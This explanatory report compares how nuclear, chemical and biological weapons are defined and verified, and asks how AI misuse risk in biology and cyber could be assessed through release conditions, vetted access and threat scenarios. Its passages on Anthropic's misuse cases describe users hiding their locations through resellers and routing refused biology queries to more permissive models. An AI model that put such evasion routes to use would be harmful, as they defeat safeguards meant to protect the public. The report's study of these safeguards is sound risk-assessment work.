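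The significant quantity is the amount of nuclear material that the IAEA aims not to miss. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects that writers often misdescribe it as the minimum amount needed for a bomb. It does not define a nuclear weapon or measure harm. Because it determines when somebody has to act, it is more like an AI company's capability threshold than a definition of catastrophe.

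### A chemical weapon is a matter of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993, defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Weight alone would be a poor test, because factories handle toxic substances by the tonne for ordinary reasons. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), explains that the convention treats every toxic chemical, and every chemical used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the treaty permits. This rule is called the general purpose criterion, and the OPCW applies it.

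Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the permitted purposes for toxic chemicals rather than the forbidden ones: peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military purposes that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. The same tear gas is therefore permitted when police use it on rioters but counts as a chemical weapon when soldiers use it as a method of warfare.

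After the attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, people asked whether a chemical as common as chlorine could be a chemical weapon at all. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, answered that chlorine is one whenever somebody releases it deliberately to harm people or animals. The number of victims makes no difference to the definition.

If the rule depended only on purpose, an owner could evade it by lying. Article II therefore also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the stated purpose. Inspectors can check the amount even when they can't verify the motive. For example, a small laboratory that kept several tonnes of a highly toxic chemical would struggle to explain why it needed that much for research.

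The convention lists chemicals in three "schedules", but the annex that contains them, in a copy published by the Parliament of Canada, states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention, says the chemicals were listed because of their toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial utility. Some checks also cover factories that make unlisted organic chemicals. If someone invents a new poison for use as a weapon, the ban covers it immediately, although routine inspections may not.

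### The same rule for biology, without inspectors

According to NTI's summary, Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) similarly prohibits biological agents and toxins of "types and quantities" that have no protective or peaceful justification, along with equipment for delivering them. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, credits this wording with keeping the ban up to date as science changed. If someone used AI to design an organism as a weapon, Article I would cover it without amendment.

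Biology has an agreed definition of a weapon but lacks the means to test whether something meets it. The BWC has no agreed list of agents, no threshold quantities and no inspectors. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that the convention had 189 parties in November 2026 but still no independent body to verify what they do. *Biological Agents*, a reference profile on the United Nations disaster website PreventionWeb, has a heading for "Metrics and numeric limits", but the text under it begins with the general purpose criterion instead of a number.

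Governments tried to fill the gap in the early 1990s, when a group of experts studied possible verification measures. Dando and Whitby (2025), who were involved as members of civil society, recall that a special conference of the treaty's members agreed on a mandate to negotiate further measures in September 1994. The talks produced a draft with a list of agents that was not meant to be complete. They failed in 2001, and for two decades members did not discuss verification within the treaty's framework. Revill reports that when a working group returned to the subject in December 2023, countries had different ideas of what verification should cover, and several wanted more clarity about what a biological weapon was.

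Threshold quantities were a particular problem. Negotiators pointed out in 1999 that microorganisms reproduce, so a culture below a limit in the morning could exceed it by the evening, whereas seven kilograms of plutonium in a locked store will still weigh about seven kilograms next year. An inspector therefore learns much less from finding a small amount of a living agent than from finding less than a significant quantity of plutonium.

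### What lists of agents do and miss

Some countries have made their own lists. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program requires registration and oversight for research on the most dangerous pathogens, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls, harmonises lists of pathogens and dual-use equipment.

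With these lists, people can apply the rules without judging motives. A laboratory manager can look up an organism to see whether the rules apply, and an official can ask to see the registration. Neither needs to know whether a new research project is really about vaccines. This is a large advantage over the BWC, whose Article I gives the manager almost no guidance for day-to-day work.

The drawback of a list is that it covers only what someone has thought to include. Revill warns that any list for the BWC would take a long time to negotiate and would still leave gaps for new agents. The range of targets also makes a list harder to write, since one that doctors compiled for human disease would be of little use against a threat to wheat. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, includes threats to agriculture and to materiel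 (military equipment and supplies), as well as risks that AI makes possible.

Lists of agents also don't cover chatbots or written advice. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, makes this point in one of three background papers in the Federation's publication, noting that existing biosecurity laws focus on pathogens and physical materials. A person could get a great deal of help from a model before handling anything on a list, and some would never handle anything at all. Defining the risk by the list would miss both groups, though only a few of these people would be dangerous.

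### Testing the possible causes

Several differences between these weapons might explain why some have firmer definitions than others. The table sets five of them against the cases.

| Possible cause | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable material | Yes | Yes | Toxins, but not living agents | Computing power, but not ability |
| Scarce input | Yes | Mostly not | Mostly not | For training large models, not for using them |
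| Record of past events | Two attacks in 1945 | Long | Shorter | Short, and mostly outside biology |
| Institution that keeps the definition | IAEA | OPCW | None with inspectors | None in common |
| Few civilian uses | For some materials | For some listed chemicals | No | No |
| What governments have agreed | Quantities and inspections | A ban by purpose, lists and inspections | A ban by purpose | No common definition |

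The biological column shows that governments can agree on a ban defined by purpose even when these conditions are mostly absent. They agreed on one in 1972, when living agents were as hard to count as they are now and the civilian uses of biology were already enormous. The causes therefore need to explain only why inspectors can apply the nuclear and chemical definitions while nobody can apply the biological one in the same way.

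A weapon can have an agreed definition even if its materials are common and have many civilian uses. Plutonium is hard to make, which helps the IAEA, but many toxic chemicals are cheap and widely used in civilian industry, and the OPCW still inspects the factories that make them. The number of civilian uses does seem to affect the form of the definition. If a material has few, a rule can simply be based on quantity, but if it has many, the rule has to be based on purpose, and officials then need some other way to decide whom to inspect.

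A history of use was one reason for putting a chemical on a schedule. But that history did not determine which ban came first. Armies had used chemical weapons openly and on a large scale in the First World War, yet the BWC came 21 years before the CWC. The record of nuclear attacks is very short, but the significant quantity depends on physics and engineering, which people can study without another war.

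The remaining possible explanations are countability and the presence of an institution, and toxins help to separate them. Both conventions ban toxins, which are poisons that living organisms make, as weapons. Two of them are on Schedule 1 of the CWC, so the OPCW's verification system covers them. The BWC bans the same two toxins for much the same purposes but has no inspectors. Since the material is the same under both treaties, only the institution can explain the difference in this case.

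The institutions differ greatly in size. Revill puts the BWC's 2023 budget at $2.1 million, which paid for meetings and a four-person support unit. In 2022, the OPCW spent more than $32 million on verification and inspections, about 15 times as much, and the IAEA allocated more than $166 million to nuclear verification, about 79 times as much. The IAEA carried out 2,975 verification missions that year, while the OPCW carried out 241 facility inspections per year before the pandemic.

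Biology needs more than a bigger budget, though, because governments pay for inspectors when they think the inspectors will find something out. Russia and China have supported some form of routine inspection under the BWC, but the United States has doubted its value, partly because there are so many places to inspect. About 17,000 institutions published biology papers in 2022, and visiting each once at the OPCW's pre-pandemic rate would take about 70 years. Most would not interest a weapons inspector, but someone would have to decide which ones would. Parts of the pharmaceutical industry also objected to the 2001 proposals because they feared intrusive inspections.

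Biological agents could not be counted and had many civilian users, so an inspectorate looked less worthwhile, and without one there was nobody to work out a common test. This explanation fits the cases better than any single cause does, but three kinds of weapon are too few to prove it, and diplomacy could have gone differently in 2001.

### Why AI misuse is harder still

Computing power is the closest thing AI has to a countable material, and it already helps determine which models California's Senate Bill 53 covers. But it measures only what went into a model, and the danger depends on what the model can help people do. Tests of a model's abilities measure that more directly, but Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists notes in another background paper that it is still unclear how to turn their results into measures of risk. No rule converts a score of 80% on a virology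 test into an expected number of deaths in the way that physics relates an amount of plutonium to the explosion it can produce.

Like biological agents, AI models are easy to multiply, so threshold quantities don't work for them either. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy them at almost no cost. Stephenson points out that developers cannot withdraw open-weight models after release. An inspector who found one copy would not know how many others existed.

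The general purpose criterion copes with chemicals that have thousands of innocent uses, but it is hard to apply to AI because it depends on the purpose for which someone makes, holds or uses a chemical. The company that makes an AI model usually does not know the person who misuses it. The company's purpose is to sell a useful product, which would pass almost any test of intent. The user's purpose may be murder, but the company cannot know that when it releases the model and may never find out. The check on quantities does not transfer either. Several tonnes of poison in a small laboratory look suspicious, but a student using a very capable model to revise for an exam does not, even if the same model could help someone cause terrible harm.

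AI also changes much faster than what older definitions cover. The IAEA's values for uranium date from its first safeguards glossary, in 1980. According to Stephenson, studies by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND in early 2024 found at most a small uplift from AI models, but by May 2025 Anthropic had added extra precautions for a new model because its relevant knowledge and capabilities kept improving. If a committee took three years to agree on a dangerous level of capability, its definition could describe models that few people still used.

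Another difference is that the IAEA counts plutonium it does not own, while AI companies mostly choose the tests for their own models, run them and decide what the results mean. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* calls the companies' frameworks useful but says that they follow no common standard and are vulnerable to competitive pressure. It adds that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for requiring outside audits or a review before release. A common reference does not always need a treaty (cybersecurity specialists keep public catalogues of software flaws), but somebody has to maintain it, and it is not obvious who would do so for AI and biology. Chaudhry asks whether a model that can design DNA should count as a munition, a software product or a public health matter, and each answer would make a different agency responsible for the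 reference.

### The warning from Washington

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute brought more than 50 people to Washington to discuss how the AI and biosecurity communities define and assess these risks. They came from universities, industry and government, including the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The Federation published its account of the meeting in January 2026.

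The background papers state the disagreement most clearly. Stephenson calls the lack of widespread agreement on the nature of the risks, and on what to do about them, a fundamental challenge. His example is the continuing debate over how much different kinds of information from a language model matter to biological risk. Yong-Bee Lim, also of the Federation, writes that the communities involved disagree about which risks are most likely and which deserve priority. Some experts see biological weapons as inevitable, while others see serious barriers to developing them. Lim adds that the meaning of "biosecurity" is expanding as countries merge it with public health.

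Participants agreed more in the discussion on the day. They broadly accepted that AI could help more people and increase what skilled people can do, and many thought that several layers of defence could reduce the risk now. Their main complaint was about evidence. One participant noted that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models created in 2022. According to the account, biology's uncertain data and the practical skill needed for laboratory work also make it harder to set a credible baseline.

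The Federation's report advises policymakers to choose measures that suit particular actors and settings, rather than import a "one-size-fits-all" approach from the control of weapons of mass destruction. One reason is that many existing frameworks assume that only a few well-resourced organisations have the most dangerous biological capabilities. A similar assumption was reasonable for plutonium, but widely available chatbots may make it less reasonable for biology.

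The warning deserves some weight, but the meeting took place in one capital, the Future of Life Institute helped to pay for it, and the published account reports what "several" or "many" people thought without giving numbers. The warning also slightly oversimplifies the older systems, which take different approaches. The IAEA counts material and ignores intent, while the OPCW defines chemical weapons first by intent and uses lists to organise inspections. To copy the IAEA's "significant quantity" for AI, a government would need a number that nobody knows how to derive. The chemical convention's separation of a broad ban from a short list of things to check is more flexible, though a government that copied it would still have to deal with companies and users who have different purposes.

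In the Federation's publication, Chaudhry does not entirely dismiss older models either. The piece mentions a proposal to license the riskiest biological AI tools in a way that resembles nuclear controls, but only if such capabilities clearly emerge.

### How firm is the older agreement?

Nuclear and chemical definitions are arguably less firm than they look. The US Department of Energy uses a plutonium threshold of 4 kg, while the IAEA uses 8 kg, because, as Moore explains, they make different assumptions about the adversary. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that the IAEA's thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are not technically defensible and should fall by a factor of about eight.

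The significant quantities have stayed the same partly because lowering them would be expensive. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would require inspections about twice as often, at an agency that arguably never has enough funds, so any change becomes a political dispute among member states. The significant quantity therefore reflects judgements about both how much material a bomb needs and how much governments will pay for detection. A precise number also does not help with material that inspectors do not know about. The IAEA strengthened its system in the 1990s after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states that already had comprehensive agreements with it.

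The chemical definition also leaves some questions unresolved. It relies on intent, which people can hide. The OPCW acknowledges that the convention does not name chemicals that act on the central nervous system, so their status depends on the general purpose criterion. Governments have not agreed on how to decide whether some old chemical weapons have deteriorated too far to be usable.

These objections show that the older definitions are compromises, so the 8 kg figure is not a scientific ideal that AI researchers have failed to match. But disagreements about plutonium start from a published number with a stated use. The rival values differ by a factor of two or eight, and Moore can explain how a change would affect the inspection timetable. Definitions of catastrophe for AI and biology differ by a factor of millions, and were often written to answer different questions.

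The chemical convention's reliance on intent is less of a weakness because the treaty also tests quantities and the OPCW's Technical Secretariat runs a verification system. Article I of the BWC relies on intent without that support. Most AI safeguards have even less support because they are voluntary. An AI company can usually change a voluntary threshold on its own, whereas the IAEA's member states would have to debate any change to the significant quantity.

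## How does the use of a capability change the assessment of its risk?

The same substance, tool or piece of advice can help one person prevent a disease and another spread it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) points out that several countries tried to turn botulinum toxin into a weapon, and that doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how researchers took a model built to find new medicines and, within hours, used it to propose tens of thousands of poisonous molecules. A chatbot's explanation of why a vaccine has stopped protecting people is useful both to someone who wants to improve the vaccine and to someone who wants it to fail.

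Risk depends on the use case, meaning who uses something and what for. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a different user changes the probability of a scenario, even if the item and its worst possible consequence stay the same. Under the general purpose criterion, whether a chemical is prohibited depends on its intended purpose, but an AI developer has to decide whether to release a model before it knows any user's purpose.

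### Four things to assess

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that the risk depends on users' expertise and intent, their access to laboratories and materials, and the safeguards in place, as well as on what the AI can do. An assessor can examine any of four things, and each leaves a gap:

| What the assessor examines | What the assessor can learn | What the assessor can miss |
|---|---|---|
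| The item, such as a pathogen or a chatbot's answer | Whether it matches something on a list | Its purpose, and anything too new to be listed |
| The capability of a model or method | What people could do with it, before anyone has tried | Whether anyone would do harm with it, and how much good it does |
| The user | Identity, skill, employer and stated aims | Hidden aims and borrowed accounts |
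| The release condition | How many people can use it, and which people | What they do once they have access |

Examining the user may not reveal the intent behind the work, because even an honest user may not know its purpose. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

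Release conditions are easier to establish because the developer chooses them. But developers of biological tools do not seem to base that choice on how dangerous a tool is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a detailed assessment of 57 leading tools that found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it. Of the tools the assessment classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

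### American research rules

Biologists were arguing about how a capability's use affects its risk long before AI companies were. In the United States, much of the argument has been about which experiments the government should fund. The first federal policy on "dual-use research of concern", in 2012, covered a project only if it involved one of 15 listed agents or toxins and could produce one of seven listed effects. Most scientists could tell from the list of agents that the policy didn't cover their work.

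In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write a new policy. Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. In May and June, the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, issued instructions for carrying out the order, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

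The new US policy, dated 20 July 2026, replaces a 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, according to the federal preparedness agency ASPR (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research.

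Under the policy of the United States Government (2026), an experiment with any biological agent loses federal funding if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or recreating one that has died out. The government may still fund an experiment that could only potentially lead to one of these outcomes, provided that an independent body has reviewed it and recommended funding.

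Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of the policy's outcomes to the Fink Report of 2004, a study of dual-use biology. The main changes are that the policy drops the list of agents and that the government now refuses to fund the most dangerous work, which it used to review. The government therefore assesses an experiment by the capability it might create instead of the agent it uses.

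Purpose still plays only a small part in the assessment. A footnote says that a project's contribution to medical countermeasures should be weighed against its possible harm. The identity of those doing the research matters more, since the government will not fund any life-science research in a "country of concern", even if the experiment is harmless.

Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky virology for the group Biosafety Now, welcomes the extra review for uncertain cases because any list leaves gaps. The disadvantage is that scientists now have to predict consequences. A principal investigator must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition, and failing to recognise and report dangerous results can lead to a loss of federal funding for up to five years. "Significant negative societal consequences" has no numerical threshold, so two careful scientists could judge the same experiment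 differently.

Supporters of tighter rules share this concern. Marc Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has long argued for stricter oversight, but he thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins argues that the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Others studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a further concern that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

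Agencies still have to publish guidance on how they will apply the definition. The policy gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027, although a law-firm summary, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, says 120 days. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the guidance and the review system exist.

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research largely exempts AI. Researchers may use federal money to build biological AI models or design new forms of biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves a country or institution of concern. Review begins when they propose to make the agent. The administration had warned in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that AI could open new routes to harmful pathogens, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring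 AI dangers* (2026). For now, a group of officials will only monitor the field. The exemption makes sense if the danger begins in the laboratory, but it leaves oversight of the design stage to AI companies and universities.

### Two methods in one European law

The European Union's AI Act mostly classifies AI systems by use. It bans a few uses and treats others as high-risk, including ranking job applicants and deciding who gets credit. A shop that used the same ranking method to recommend films would have few duties under the Act. Classifying by use works here because both the seller of recruitment software and the employer who buys it know what it is for.

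The Act assesses general-purpose models by capability instead of use. A model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's Senate Bill 53. The legislators had little choice, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to list. A list would also miss people who intend to kill, since they are unlikely to declare that use. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, so a specialised biological tool could escape assessment by either use or capability.

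### The same model on different terms

Neither method takes much account of how many people can use a model. Anterola and colleagues put this into their calculation of expected harm with a single multiplier:

E[H_r] = s_r × E[H]

Here E[H] is the expected extra harm per year from a model if anyone could use it through a public online service. The multiplier s_r is the exposure under release condition r relative to public access, for which s_r is 1. If restrictions prevented half of the expected harm, s_r would be 0.5. It can exceed 1 if the model's weights can be downloaded, because people can then copy the model, alter it and remove its safeguards.

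The worked example concerns cyberattacks, for which there is more data than for biology. It takes a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, and compares the extra harm with a reference level of $1 billion a year:

| Release condition | Multiplier | Extra harm per year | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | Yes |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion | Yes |
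| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | Yes |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | No |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion | No |

The model would get the same score on a test of its abilities in every row, but the verdict changes between the third row and the fourth. If the figures were right, a developer could offer the model to vetted users and stay below the reference level, but offering it to the public would exceed that level by a factor of nearly 70.

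However, the multipliers are guesses. Anterola and colleagues call them "uncited author priors" and say a real audit would have to measure them. The reference level is also loose, because it is taken from California's threshold for a single incident, while these figures are totals for a whole year of mostly small crimes. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

The conclusion about public access holds despite considerable uncertainty. The dollar figures rest on the $500 billion estimate of yearly cybercrime losses, and the figure for public access stays far above $1 billion across that estimate's whole range. The conclusion about vetted users is much weaker. Vetting would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access level to keep the risk below the reference level. The guesses in the table average about 0.5%, so the conclusion reverses if they are too low by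 a little more than a factor of three.

How much vetting reduces the harm also depends on who the attackers are. The multiplier for vetted users is 0.001 for the least skilled attackers, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 0.09 for state-level attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. In the example, nearly three-quarters of the harm comes from the two least skilled groups, whom vetting mostly excludes. If the same $67.9 billion of harm came entirely from state-level attackers, vetted access would leave about $6.1 billion, well above the reference level.

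This makes it risky to apply the result to biology. Vetting should work well if the main danger is a novice with a chatbot, but much less well if the danger comes from trained people with laboratories, who are the most likely to pass.

### Scientists who hid where they were

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses, and two involved toxins and venoms. All the users were in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they or the resellers they used had hidden their locations. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

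Some of the facts came directly from messages and account records. One scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application that described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. Another exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. A third user had it draft a whole grant application in about an hour. A fourth was developing painkillers and other medicines from a class of toxins that also has harmful uses. A fifth told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and proteins vague in progress reports for a national research programme.

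Other statements in the report are inferences. Anthropic later saw write-ups of the first project's research and concluded that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It thought the second scientist's group probably had physical samples because of how the files described them. It estimated that Claude had given this scientist only limited, mostly clerical help, because the company's filters had confined the work to its weakest models.

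Anthropic drew no conclusion on the most important question, the scientists' intent: "We do not assert that they intended harm." Some of the news coverage went further. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* opened with "several potential plots", although it later explained that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* told readers that the cases "provide evidence of capability". Anthropic had written those words about laboratory-style tests of its models, whereas it had presented the cases as evidence of what people do with the models.

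A hidden location is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because a cancer researcher in the same country would also have to hide theirs. Military funding is ambiguous, since armies also need vaccines. The request for vague descriptions is more suspicious, though scientists often keep unpublished work from rivals and governments keep many harmless things secret. Together these signs justify a closer look, but they do not establish what anyone intended. Outsiders cannot investigate further because the details are confidential.

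Anthropic did not need to settle the matter before banning the accounts in the two toxin cases, because they had broken its rules on location. Its biological filter had let most of that work through by design, since it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from studying new molecules.

### If only use counted, or only capability

If assessors judged AI by use alone, they would have nothing to judge before release, when nobody has used the model yet. After release, the developer of a model with downloadable weights would not see what people did with it. A company that runs its own service can see more, but some customers have agreements under which it keeps no record of their messages. Even Anthropic, which had read a great deal of what these scientists wrote, could not say what the work was for. Waiting for proof of harmful use is reasonable with a recruitment program,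 because a court can correct its mistakes, but it is a poor plan when the harm could be a disease that spreads from person to person.

Judging risk by capability alone avoids waiting to see how the capability is used, but it also catches many ordinary scientists. Anthropic had reason to closely watch users linked to institutions of hostile states, but when it checked 30 days of their activity, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

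The problem gets worse when the dangerous users are a tiny minority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask a model about biology and 10 of them intend serious harm. A filter that stops 90% of the harmful users and only 5% of the others would stop 9 harmful users and about 50,000 others. That might still be worth it if one of the 9 could have started a pandemic. But judging this would require comparing that chance with the medicines and vaccines the 50,000 would have worked on, and a capability test doesn't measure either.

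Anthropic has accepted some of this drawback. It could show that its 2025 models were far from being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. It can no longer show this for its newest models, so it restricts how models such as Claude Fable 5 answer a wide range of dual-use biology questions.

### Vetted access

A vetted-access programme tries to recover the benefits lost to such restrictions. The developer uses capability tests to decide which functions are too dangerous for the public, then offers those functions to people whose identity and work it has checked. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's cyber abilities "High" under its own framework and started a programme called Trusted Access when it released the model in April 2026. Anthropic concludes from its toxin cases that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to provide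 the most advanced biological capabilities. It would combine them with filters on the riskiest content and enough stored data to notice misuse.

The argument for vetting users is fairly strong. No filter can determine a person's intentions from a technical question, so a company that wants to help vaccine researchers without helping everyone needs information from outside the conversation, such as the person's employer, publication record or laboratory approval. Vetting also makes users easier to trace, which may deter people who would have misused the system anonymously.

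But checking people's identity does not show why they are asking. The people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, and some might have passed the check if not for their location. Most of Biopreparat's staff would have passed too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly notes that insiders can get around verification and monitoring because they already have authorisation. The programme would also tend to favour well-known institutions in approved countries, so a scientist at a small university elsewhere could have an excellent reason for asking but be unable to prove it.

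A company can also call its access "trusted" without showing that it keeps anyone out. Anterola and colleagues would ask for evidence of how often identity checks accept false applicants, how often outsiders take over approved accounts, how often users get past the safeguards, whether anyone could steal the weights, and whether customers buy access on behalf of others. They warn that some of these figures may not be publicly available. Buying on behalf of others is especially important to check because of resellers. After Anthropic banned the accounts in its first virus case, the operator of the reselling platform returned within days.

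Each company can vet only its own users. The same platform had started to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models when Claude would refuse them, and many of the specialised tools that assessors consider dangerous are free to download. How much a vetted-access programme reduces the overall risk therefore depends on what the people it turns away can get elsewhere.

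## How is a threat scenario specified?

A threat scenario describes who causes what harm to whom, by what general route and with what help from AI. It is one entry in Kaplan and Garrick's list of things that can go wrong. It also records which attackers a developer has in mind and what they could do without its model. Whether vetting users reduces risk depends on these assumptions.

The statement "AI helps terrorists" is too vague to be a threat scenario. The terrorists could be one angry teenager or a well-funded group with its own laboratory, and the help could be anything from proofreading a manifesto to planning an attack. Two experts could agree with the statement while picturing events with very different probabilities.

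*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) begins with a three-part outline of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The hazard is a model with relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Nobody could attach a probability to this outline without knowing who the attacker is and what that person could do without the model. Chin calls this work "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. Misuse always has an attacker, so either term would fit here.

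### Filling in the fields

The table takes the vague claim and fills it in, one field at a time, with an invented example.

| Field | Vague version | Specified version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor tier | "Terrorists" | One person with an undergraduate science degree and no laboratory |
| Target | "People" | Civilians in one city |
| General class of threat | "A bioweapon" | A known infectious disease |
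| Role of the AI | "Helps" | Answers questions through a public chatbot |
| Baseline | None | The same person with the internet but no chatbot |
| Time and money | No limit | One year and $20,000 |
| Outcome that counts as success | "An attack" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident |

The claim is now a question of whether, and by how much, the chatbot raises the chance that such a person causes more than 50 casualties within a year. The answer may be very uncertain, but experts can give estimates and dispute them knowing that they are discussing the same event.

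Anterola and colleagues use four tiers for the actor field in biology: a novice with a basic scientific education, a semi-skilled person at about master's level, an expert team with doctorates and access to a laboratory, and a state programme. They adapted the tiers from earlier work by NTI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Each tier combines skill with resources, but a person's skill and resources may fit different tiers. For example, a researcher who has just been dismissed may have an expert's training and a novice's equipment, so an assessor would have to choose a tier or describe the person separately.

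Anterola and colleagues make a civilian population the target in every scenario, because that is the usual target in writing about mass-casualty biological attacks. They vary the class of threat between known, enhanced and novel agents. Fixing the target makes the scenarios easier to compare, but it leaves out attacks on crops and livestock, which might do great economic damage without infecting anybody.

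An assessor should specify how the AI helps, because a chatbot that explains a textbook gives a different kind of help from an agent that operates specialised software on its own. Sometimes an assessor can reasonably leave AI out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, bases policy advice on generalised scenarios of biological harm because pathogens can hurt people with or without AI, and a government may want defences that work either way. Assessors can use such scenarios to identify where to intervene, but not to measure how much a particular model adds to the risk.

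To measure what the model adds, the assessor needs a baseline, and the simplest one comes from attacks that people carried out without AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that such attacks will be harder to find as attackers build AI into their ordinary work in ways that outsiders cannot see. Assessors may then have to recruit participants and withhold the model from some of them.

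The limit on time and money applies to the AI as well as to the attacker. For cyber misuse, Anterola and colleagues use a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They would fix its budget at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, because models get further when they can process more. A model that never finishes within that budget might finish with a larger one, so if the budget isn't stated, a finding that the model cannot complete the attack may only mean that the run was too short.

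Results from the same test also show why the scenario must define success. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview each completed about 22 of the 32 steps on average, but GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6. Whether the two models look equally capable therefore depends on whether success means completing steps or finishing the attack. With only ten runs each, some of the difference in finished attacks could be luck.

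### Six steps from a scenario to a number

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step method for turning scenarios into estimates. They developed and tested it on cyberattacks but also intend it for biology and some other risks.

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each one into quantities that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities without AI, to give the baseline.
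4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a figure for the whole scenario, with its uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues choose scenarios by first listing every combination of actor, target and type of attack. For actors, they suggest a five-level scale from RAND, which runs from hobbyist hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. With lists of targets and attack types, this gives 560 combinations in cyber, far too many to model. They remove the implausible ones (hobbyists don't usually attack well-guarded defence targets, for example) and favour those with historical precedent. They then check that the remaining scenarios cover the main ways AI could help attackers: making them more capable, letting them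 do more in the same time, and making new kinds of attack possible.

In the second step, Murray and colleagues break each misuse scenario into four kinds of quantity: how many actors try, how often each tries in a year, how likely they are to succeed at each stage, and how much damage a successful attack does. They keep splitting a stage until an expert can estimate it, but leave out anything the attack does not strictly need. They also avoid splits that would limit experts to a few named routes when their general sense of the stage would have covered every route.

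The baseline comes from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues secretly changed 3 of the 12 probabilities in one cyber scenario, along with the reasons for them, and sent the set to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer in a field with plenty of data, and noticing a planted error is easier than estimating a probability correctly.

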